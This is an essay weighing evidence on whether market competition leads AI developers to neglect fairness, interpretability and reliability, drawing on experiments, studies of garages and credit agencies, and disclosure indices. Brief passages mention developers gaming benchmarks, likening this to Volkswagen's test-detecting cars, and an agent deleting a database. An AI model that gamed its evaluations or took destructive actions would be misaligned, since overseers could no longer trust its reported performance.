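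The findings about rivals are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs to estimate what changed the odds of an unsafe choice. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The effect was weaker in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which accounts for each pair's general tendency towards unsafe play. For players who had just chosen safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

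The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, although the paper's title refers to it. After a round in which both players chose safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step the player was ahead. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the analysis. After a round in which the player chose unsafe and the opponent chose safe, the estimate was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these patterns establishes a cause, because every choice depends on everything both players did earlier.

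They then simulated a population of players who tend to imitate whoever earns more. Players could always play safe, always play unsafe, or open with either and then copy the opponent's last choice. Always playing unsafe did best under the 10% cap, opening unsafe and then copying under the 60% cap, and opening safe and then copying under the 90% cap. The simulation came closest to the participants' behavior when imitation was weak and random changes of strategy were common, so it reproduces the averages but doesn't show that participants reasoned this way.

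The experiment also did not vary competition. Every participant had one rival and the same prize, so it cannot measure crowding out, which is the difference between how people play with a rival and how they would play alone. Since the unsafe choice paid more in every round even without the prize, many people might have chosen it with no rival. A better test would include players who race against a fixed target, with the same payments and risk. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but their design cannot show that this would work.

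Earlier experiments on contests varied the competition itself. People often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took almost everything, though the effect depended on factors such as sex and previous results. These studies support the general idea that competition can increase risk-taking, but they tested it in small games about money.

The copying result may partly carry over to AI. Participants saw every choice their opponent made, whereas an AI developer sees a rival's release dates and benchmark scores but little of its testing. A developer might therefore copy a rival's speed without knowing whether the rival had cut tests to move faster. In the experiment, the player who took the risk also bore the whole loss from a setback. Where outsiders bear the harm, a developer has even less reason to be cautious.

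### Engineers and biased predictions

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) gave each of about 400 machine-learning engineers the realistic job of writing a program to predict people's maths test scores from details on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the job counted as graded homework, and 31% of the bootcamp group had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The rest were freelancers hired online. The researchers then used the programs to predict the scores of 20,000 people whose real scores they knew, so they could measure bias directly. They also tested each program on pairs of applicants who differed only in gender.

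The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first group received data with realistic gaps, like company records that cover only the applicants who were hired. The second received data without those gaps. The third received the data with gaps and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for the gaps. Within each group, the researchers also randomly varied the rewards for good predictions.

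Flawed data caused most of the bias. Better data helped partly because they were more accurate, but a third of the benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more strongly to rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate by making the errors less erratic, but it did not make them less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

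Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But programs written by two men tended to make the same errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's programs gave better results than averaging those of two men's.

These results support two of the explanations of neglect that do not involve competition, flawed data and a lack of training. Competition could still be a cause of the flawed data. Collecting records on people a company usually misses takes money and time, and a company in a hurry can save both by not collecting them. The experiment cannot test this because the researchers varied data, advice and rewards, but not the amount of competition. All the bootcamp participants were already competing for good grades.

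The results should carry over well to ordinary prediction tools, such as software that ranks job applicants, because the task was nearly the same. They carry over less well to large language models, whose developers gather enormous amounts of text instead of working from a fixed table of applicants. In both cases, a company that rewards accuracy but does not pay for good data may lose some of the effort that the reward could have produced.

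### What the public would give up for accuracy

Competition pushes companies towards what their customers want, so the neglect of interpretability may partly reflect demand. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) examines this in seven surveys and survey experiments with 2,475 people who were not AI experts. In the first, 170 Americans read descriptions of 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the system could explain its decisions in non-technical terms, "even if it performs accurately". The typical rating was 4 out of 5, and it did not depend significantly on whether the AI made the decision itself or only advised a person.

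People's ratings of how important it is for AI to give explanations varied much more with the use than between countries. Reviewing parole typically scored 5, reporting political news 3 and organising pictures 2, while samples matched to the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom by age, sex and race gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. In both countries, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points higher when the AI was allocating something scarce. To test whether stakes and scarcity caused these differences, Nussberger and colleagues wrote four versions of each of five cases, such as allocating vaccines or choosing whom to hire, and varied the two factors separately. Higher stakes and scarcity each raised the ratings.

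When participants then had to choose between an AI system that was easier to understand and one that was more accurate, they put accuracy first, especially where the stakes were high and resources were scarce. These were the same conditions in which they had rated explanations most important.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose among three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well people could understand them. They preferred accuracy in two healthcare cases, but in two cases outside healthcare they valued explanations at least as much, partly because people can learn from an explanation and improve their prospects.

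A hospital supplier that gives up interpretability for accuracy may therefore be giving patients what they would choose. If a company without rivals would have kept the more interpretable model, competition would still have crowded out interpretability, but customers might be glad of it. The same reasoning would not excuse a lender or an employer for making this choice, since the juries wanted explanations more outside healthcare.

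Both studies measured opinions rather than purchases, and Nussberger and colleagues published theirs shortly before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most of the public. They also asked people to assume that a readable system is less accurate. Rudin's work on tabular data suggests that developers can often make a model readable without losing accuracy, in which case the public's preference for accuracy is no argument against a readable model.

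### Garages that compete to pass cars

Fernández Domingos and Han say that direct evidence on racing and unsafe technology is limited. Other industries offer much larger comparisons, and one of the largest involves pollution tests for cars. New York State licenses private garages to carry out the tests and fixes the price. A driver whose car fails faces a repair bill, so a garage can attract drivers by being lenient, which is illegal.

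*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It defined a garage's rivals as the other garages within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Overall, 93% of cars passed. After adjusting for mileage, age, make, model, year and neighbourhood, each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, or roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should fail. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a garage had about six rivals.

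Pass rates might be higher in busy areas because the cars there are better or because garages learn tricks from one another. Bennett and colleagues tested these explanations on 442 garages that serve only their owners' vehicles, such as those of the New York City police. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other garages were close by. The researchers also used a change in the testing rules. A mechanic can cheat by clearing the fault codes from a car's computer, but this also resets sensors that need many miles of driving to become ready again. Cars built up to 2000 could pass with two sensors not ready, while later cars were allowed only one, which made this way of cheating harder. The effect of competition was strong for the older cars and almost zero for the newer ones.

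| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars built up to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars built from 2001 | about 0 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages open for a year or less | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not significant) |

Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, so garages had less reason to please them. Where new garages had no close rival, they were stricter than established ones, but they became lenient much faster as the number of rivals grew. Within a year, 40% of the new garages had stopped testing. The rest needed repeat customers, and Bennett and colleagues found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the following year.

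Several independent comparisons agree, which is good evidence that competition can cause misconduct, but the effect is small. Earlier studies of an older test of tailpipe exhaust estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Much cheating therefore probably happens even without a nearby rival, wherever customers want it and regulators rarely notice. But a garage with no rival within two blocks may still compete with one a mile away, so the comparison probably understates the full effect of competition.

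Outside auditing is the AI market that most resembles vehicle inspection. If developers could choose and pay the auditor that checks their systems, an auditor with many rivals would have reason to be lenient, and people who never bought the system would bear the harm. The comparison with developers themselves is looser, because a driver gains directly from an unearned pass, whereas an employer gains nothing from bias in its hiring software and may simply not notice it.

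Carmakers are more comparable to AI developers, because they design the product being tested. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research into the difference between cars' emissions in tests and on the road. Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that could detect a test and change how the car behaved. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available, and found that fiercer competition led to more cheating. AI developers face a similar temptation when a benchmark differs from ordinary use, because they can improve the score without improving what customers receive.

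### Credit ratings

A credit rating predicts how likely a company is to repay its debts, so research on ratings measures the reliability of predictions. Companies pay for their own ratings and want high ones, but the investors who use the ratings for free want accurate ones. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings in the United States. Then the share held by a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007, with faster growth in some industries than in others.

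Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's market share to study how Moody's and S&P responded to competition between 1995 and 2006. Both agencies' ratings rose with Fitch's share. When that share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical variation in the data, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The figure fell to one in nine when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, and it was one in 17 for individual bonds. Ratings also became a poorer guide to the interest rates that investors demanded.

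The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. Where Fitch had a small market share, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that defaults there were not inherently harder to predict. Companies also could not have hidden a bad rating by shopping around, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond whether or not the borrower pays for a rating.

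In Becker and Milbourn's explanation, a rating agency accepts losing money today when an honest rating annoys a paying client, because a good reputation brings future profits. A new rival reduces those future profits and so weakens the agency's reason to stay honest. Reputation might also restrain AI companies, so by this account competition could weaken that restraint. The effect would be strongest where mistakes take years to come to light, as they can with the many bonds first rated 10 or 20 years before they fall due.

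Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They also measured competition by Fitch's market share, but allowed for unobserved features of each industry that might affect both that share and the ratings. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the ratings.

Evidence from other countries is mixed as well. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers the ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Stronger pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023), an article from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, summarises a study of Japan after US regulators formally recognised JCR, a local agency. S&P's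 market power there weakened, and its ratings of Japanese companies then rose compared with its ratings elsewhere.

The ratings evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence from garages, but it does suggest where to expect trouble in AI. Software that scores applicants for loans or jobs resembles credit ratings in that the people who depend on the score do not pay for it and errors take a long time to show.

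### Where more rivals helped

More competition has sometimes improved predictions. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found positive effects of competition among equity analysts, who forecast companies' results for investors. They point out that investors indirectly pay for the analysts' work and soon learn whether a forecast was right. They also cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when the market went from one rating agency to two.

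Results for other kinds of quality are also mixed. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which car dealers and supermarkets with more rivals kept more goods in stock. Customers notice empty shelves, so shops that don't restock lose business. But hospitals that competed for liver transplants exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Like the shops, the hospitals served their own customers, but partly at the expense of patients elsewhere.

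Mortgage lending provides evidence on fairness. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared the interest rates that US borrowers of different ethnic groups paid on loans backed by government-sponsored companies or insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Because this protection covers the lender's losses if a borrower defaults, borrowers whom the backers treat as equally risky should pay about the same. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year.

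The gap on loans backed by the government-sponsored companies was about the same at online lenders as at other lenders. Online lenders had a smaller gap on FHA loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Other economists question the size of the gap on FHA loans, because a borrower who pays a higher rate may have paid less in upfront fees.

This study is the market comparison closest to the concern about fair AI, because online lenders rely more on software and less on loan officers. The software did not remove the unequal treatment, though it may have reduced it on some loans. But Bartlett and colleagues compared two kinds of lender, not places with many lenders and places with few, so their result is only weak evidence about the effects of rivalry. Online lenders may also differ from banks in technology, costs and customers. A stronger test would be to follow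 the older lenders' rates in places that online lenders entered at different times, and check whether the gap between ethnic groups narrowed after each arrival.

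## What AI companies publish and disclose

AI companies publish research papers and release documents with new models. Several research teams have counted or scored these papers and documents to find out which goals companies work on.

Such records are limited evidence, because a company can do work that it never publishes, and a long, detailed report can describe a poor test. A missing document also doesn't show whether rivalry, politics or lack of knowledge kept anyone from writing it. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores AI providers on their public disclosures, similarly warns that a low score means missing public evidence, not misconduct. Comparing companies with universities and non-profit groups, which have few or no customers to win, helps a little in explaining why documents are missing.

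### Papers from companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies and universities publish about making generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) safe and reliable. It draws on 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading US universities, including Stanford and MIT.

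The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "interpretability" and "benchmarking", and used an OpenAI language model to discard papers that only happened to contain these words. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. A language model also sorted each paper into one of eight categories, including testing, interpretability, ethics and bias, and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). The researchers divided credit for papers written by people from several institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

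By this count, 16% of company papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. If competition were crowding out this research, one would expect the company share to be lower, but the category is broad. Company papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Both help sell a product, because alignment makes a chatbot more helpful and buyers can see from test results what it can do. Some of the 16% is therefore ordinary product development.

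The pattern reverses for research on areas where AI already in use can do serious harm. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on eight such areas and found 67 from companies (4% of all company papers) and 217 from universities (6% of all university papers).

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
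| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

The difference between 4% and 6% is small, and the search was crude. It counted a paper as medical only if the title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it could easily miss a study of AI that reads X-rays. The true totals are probably higher for both groups. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the totals because the search used the same terms for both.

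Factual and coding errors are the exception. Companies published almost as many papers on them as universities did, so the topic makes up about twice as large a share of company research as of university research. Without that topic, the gap widens to roughly 3% for companies against 5% for universities. This fits the argument that competition rewards the kinds of reliability that buyers notice.

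Strauss and colleagues probably overstate when they conclude that only academics now give attention to research on ethics and bias in generative AI. Their charts give no number for an institution with fewer than ten papers in a category, so a company could have published several papers on bias that the charts don't show. They also say that companies increasingly treat bias as a flaw in a model's personality, to be corrected before release. The language model that categorized the papers may have put such work under alignment, since each paper could have only one category. Even so, five company papers on advertising and hiring in more than five years is very few for uses in which bias can deprive people of work.

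The gap may be fairly new. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes a study by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 machine-learning papers presented at three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. The study found no significant difference in how often company and university papers used terms related to social impact. Companies had few generative products to sell in those years, so the timing is consistent with commercial pressure as a cause of the gap. But this study counted words, while the later one sorted papers by subject, and the two drew on different papers, so they do not give a clean before-and-after comparison.

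Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a belief, common in the early AI safety movement, that the main danger comes from future systems that act on their own. A lab that holds this belief will put its safety staff on alignment and leave bias to others, even if it has no competitors. Fear of lawsuits may matter as well, because a company that publishes what its usage logs reveal about bias or manipulation may give plaintiffs evidence. A monopolist would have the same fear. Universities can't fill the gap because only the companies have detailed logs of how people use their products.

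The topics companies choose to research matter more than their number of papers suggests, because company papers average 78 citations each and university papers average 22. These averages are rough. The dataset has no usable record of an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would widen the companies' lead.

Companies may also be publishing less of what they do. The number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons. But the number also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot business to protect, so secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. If companies become more secretive, a fall in their published work on fairness will no longer be good evidence that they are doing less of it.

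### Interpretability research at the labs

AI companies appear to publish more research on interpretability than on fairness. Delaney and colleagues reviewed the technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and assigned each paper to the subject it fitted best. They included only research meant to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, so their count excludes fairness research.

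The paper has two versions, with different counts of mechanistic interpretability papers. The original version covered 61 papers, 17 of them (28%) on mechanistic interpretability. The corrected version of 25 September 2024 covers 80 papers, 19 of them (24%) on the subject, and this is the count to use. One sentence in the corrected version still credits Anthropic with 12 of the 17, a figure left over from the original. Even if Anthropic wrote neither of the two extra papers, it would still have a majority, with 12 of the 19.

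Interpretability accounts for a quarter of the safety papers these companies publish, which is a lot for a supposedly neglected goal. But safety research is itself a small part of what they publish. The share probably also overstates how much of their safety work goes to interpretability, because more of the work on some kinds of reliability goes unpublished. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies can publish interpretability research with little risk, whereas attackers can use a paper on making models robust to defeat the protection. Companies may also withhold safety research that would help a rival build a more capable model.

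Anthropic's dominance also makes it harder to blame competition alone. The other two labs produced only five to seven of the 19 papers between them, although all three compete for the same customers, investors and staff. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's interest may come from its history and values rather than ordinary corporate incentives. If so, a company can sustain this research under heavy competition when its leaders care about it. The count does not show whether Anthropic would do more without rivals, because it does not measure the staff or computing power a lab assigns to the work.

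In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found internal features of a medium-sized language model that correspond to concepts such as "unsafe code", "deception" and "bias". Strengthening or weakening one of these features changed the model's behaviour. In principle, developers could use this method to find the source of a biased answer, but Templeton and colleagues said it was still far from definitely improving safety.

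In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for faster progress on interpretability, one of the goals that competition supposedly pushes aside. He wrote that researchers were in a race to understand AI models before the models became extremely powerful, and that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in a model by 2027. Strauss and colleagues still use Anthropic as an example of misplaced effort. While it was promoting interpretability, the company also documented people using its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns. Strauss and colleagues argue that these known harms had not led to a proportionate investment in research on safeguards for products already in use.

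By 2026, critics had shifted from complaining that there was too little interpretability research to complaining that too few people used it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that the field does not sufficiently reward practical value. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without asking whether the methods have a practical use, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Researchers in other parts of machine learning have to beat an established benchmark, but interpretability has no agreed measure of success.

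Orgad and colleagues link these incentives to weak methods. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single next word, while real users ask for whole documents. Many also fail to compare a new method with simpler alternatives. In AxBench, a benchmark that makes this comparison, rewording the instructions or training the model a little further often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful, at least one reviewer judged the work insufficiently actionable.

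Researchers at the labs were coming to similar conclusions. In 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was among those who called for interpretability research to aim at demonstrable results rather than understanding for its own sake. Orgad and colleagues, who include another Google DeepMind researcher, give examples of useful work but say such successes are a small part of the literature. In one example, Anthropic examined Claude's internal activity during a safety audit. In another, a team extracted new chess concepts from an AI system and taught them to human players.

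University researchers compete for publications and prestige, and a field that rewards novelty would produce many unused methods even if there were only one AI company. Commercial secrecy makes the problem worse, though. Most interpretability methods require access to a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and companies usually keep the weights of their most powerful models private. Outsiders have to study weaker models and hope that the findings carry over to the more powerful ones.

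### What developers report about a new model

When developers release a model, they often publish a document describing its training, tests and limits. Buyers and regulators tend to rely on these documents because few can run their own tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 of these release reports from 2018 to 2025, along with 248 sources published after the models came out, mostly by outsiders.

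They scored seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic if it included no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. The scores measure the detail of the reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a full account of a badly designed bias test scores 3.

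Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for outside studies on each of the seven topics, so a study that did not cover bias would not turn up in the search for bias. A developer's report that did not cover bias stayed in the sample and scored 0 on that topic. The 2.64 average shows that outsiders who study a topic usually explain their work well, but not that outsiders as a group examine models more thoroughly than developers do.

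Comparing different kinds of developer avoids this problem. Among reports published at release, universities had an average score of 0.77, companies 0.56, non-profits 0.56 and government bodies 0.36. If competition for customers were the main reason for thin reporting, non-profits should score higher than companies, but their averages were the same. The scores for individual developers also fit this explanation poorly.

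| Developer | Type | Bias | Average of all seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Company | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Meta | Company | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | Company | 1.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | Company | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| BigScience | Research collaboration | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| EleutherAI | Non-profit | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Ai2 | Non-profit | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mistral | Company | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The biggest American companies reported more about bias than non-commercial developers did. They also have far more money and staff, and one person whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed thought that non-profits evaluate less widely because they lack resources. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that competition reduces what companies report, and Google might report even more if it had no rivals. Compared with companies, non-profits and universities had more than four times the odds of a higher score on environmental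 impact.

The trend over time is more worrying for fairness. The yearly averages below are based on Reuel and colleagues' quarterly average scores, weighted by the number of models released.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

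Reporting on bias fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024 and then stayed flat, while reporting on sensitive content barely changed between those two years. New developers who report little could have pulled the average down, but some established companies also cut back. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models, including Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

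The overall figure for 2025 was flat, but the average bias score fell from 0.57 in the first quarter to 0.32 in the second, then rose to 1.09 in the third, its highest since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in the third quarter, so four thorough reports would be enough to produce this average. The scores for sensitive content and privacy also rose sharply, which suggests that the quarter had more detailed reports in general, not that developers had regained interest in bias. One quarter is too little to show that the decline has ended, but the decline has not been steady.

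Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits in September 2025 to find out why reporting is thin. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business results or are required by regulation. Another said that sensitive content gets more attention than bias because companies fear reputational damage from an offensive answer, and bias rarely embarrasses them in the same way. This is an example of developers prioritizing problems that their customers can see.

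The interviewees also cited politics. One said that bias gets reasonable consideration but, given the political climate, is "something we downplay". This suggests that the company tests for bias more than it admits, in which case reporting fell further than testing did. But politics does not explain the timing well. Most of the decline came in 2024, so the change of US administration in January 2025 cannot have started it, though political pressure may have discouraged companies from improving. The rebound came in the same quarter in which the White House recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework.

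Others blamed the difficulty of the task. One said that bias depends heavily on context and that good tests for it do not exist. Another described how long it takes to design new tests. Answers from ten people, mostly from Europe and North America, are not enough to establish how much each cause matters, but they do show that business, politics and technical difficulty can all play a part at once, even inside a single company.

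### The fall in the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows a sharper decline. It scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a large, general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing how much energy it used in training or whether it tested for risks before release. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report an average of 40.69 and conclude that the earlier progress has been lost.

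But the 2025 index is almost a different test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 are new, and Wan and colleagues made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. Some rules became stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even if it said only that the model could generate text. Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A few rules became more lenient. For example, a company that doesn't know its energy use can earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that does.

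Wan and colleagues also scored a different set of companies each year, 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, with nine in both. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22 points in 2025, while the nine returning companies averaged 49. The paper gives the exact change in score for eight of the nine, and those eight lost about six points on average. That is about a third of the 17-point fall in the overall average, so most of the fall comes from the change in companies.

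The six-point drop is an average of very different results. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. The others lost a little. Part of Mistral's fall may come from how Wan and colleagues collected the information. In 2024 all nine companies prepared their own reports, which let them disclose things that no outsider could have found. In 2025 Mistral and Anthropic did not, so the researchers had to rely on public information. Across the whole index, companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, and the rest averaged 25.

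Some disclosures were lost regardless of the changes to the indicators. OpenAI used to name the company that supplied its computing power and no longer does. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, stopped disclosing the size of its training data, the computing power it used and its carbon emissions. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and did not disclose which behaviours it restricts or prohibits in the model, though it had for Llama 2. Wan and colleagues give these as examples and do not total them. The changed indicators therefore explain some of the fall. Nobody has measured how much, but the true decline was probably well under 17 points.

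Of the 13 companies scored in 2025, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only four evaluated the risks before release and published the results with the model. Only three offered evidence that their safeguards work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that figure, a buyer cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap between capability and risk reporting to incentives, since a good capability score helps sell a model and a published risk may encourage a lawsuit.

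The index has become less informative about fairness. Earlier editions had separate questions for unintentional harms, such as bias, and for deliberate misuse. The 2025 edition combines them under "risks", so a company's score no longer shows whether it tested for bias.

Several companies cite competition as a reason for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators by saying that it withholds the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google says that figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and that criminals could use such details to attack its systems. Google's reasons mainly concern training data, computing power and model design, all of which a rival could copy. They would not justify withholding bias test results, from which a competitor would learn very little about how to build a better model.

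Competition also rewards openness when buyers want it. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that sell to both businesses and the public averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 23. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer built and tested it. IBM advertises its openness. The sample is small, though, and the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not competing to build the most powerful models. The five frontier companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 38. Smaller developers may have less to lose by revealing their methods.

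The wide range of scores also shows that competition does not force companies to be secretive about everything. IBM earned every point for disclosing its training data and computing power, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The range may narrow because the European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition of the index to show more disclosure as a result. If companies that had cited competitors as a reason for secrecy then publish the summaries, that will support the view that a rule for everyone can remove that reason. The Act requires developers to publish little else, so there is less reason to expect a similar rise in published tests for bias.

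## Measured reliability against measured capability

Published papers and reports show only what companies choose to disclose, but outsiders can test the models. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about two years. Reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. This gap is evidence for the weak claim, that reliability gets less effort than it needs. It is harder to tell whether competition caused the gap, because every company in the test was competing.

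### How to score reliability

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency, robustness, predictability and safety on scales from 0 to 1. Their main measure of consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

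Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on the same ten tasks. One always solves the same eight and fails the other two. Since (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² both equal 1, its consistency score is 1. The other solves each task eight times in ten, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An ordinary benchmark would rate them equally. But the first agent's owner can give the two tasks it fails to a person and trust it with the rest, while the second agent's owner has to check everything. The second agent would solve a given task five times in a row only 33% of the time.

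The team's first draft, from February 2026, used a formula that gave 0 to any task with mixed results. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final paper uses the formula above. That formula still scores erratic agents a little too high, because the team runs each task only five times and an erratic agent sometimes succeeds all five times by luck. The erratic agent in the example would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

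Consistency also covers whether an agent takes similar steps in a similar order and uses similar amounts of computing. The robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75.

Predictability combines calibration with discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The team therefore uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and subtracts it from 1. This agent gets 0.79. An equally accurate agent that reports 95% confidence when right and 30% when wrong gets 0.97.

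The team calculates an agent's safety score by multiplying how often it breaks a rule by how serious the violations are, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of ten, with an average severity of 0.5, gets an excellent-looking 0.95, even if one of the violations was deleting a database. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, whose failures are mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

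### What improved and what did not

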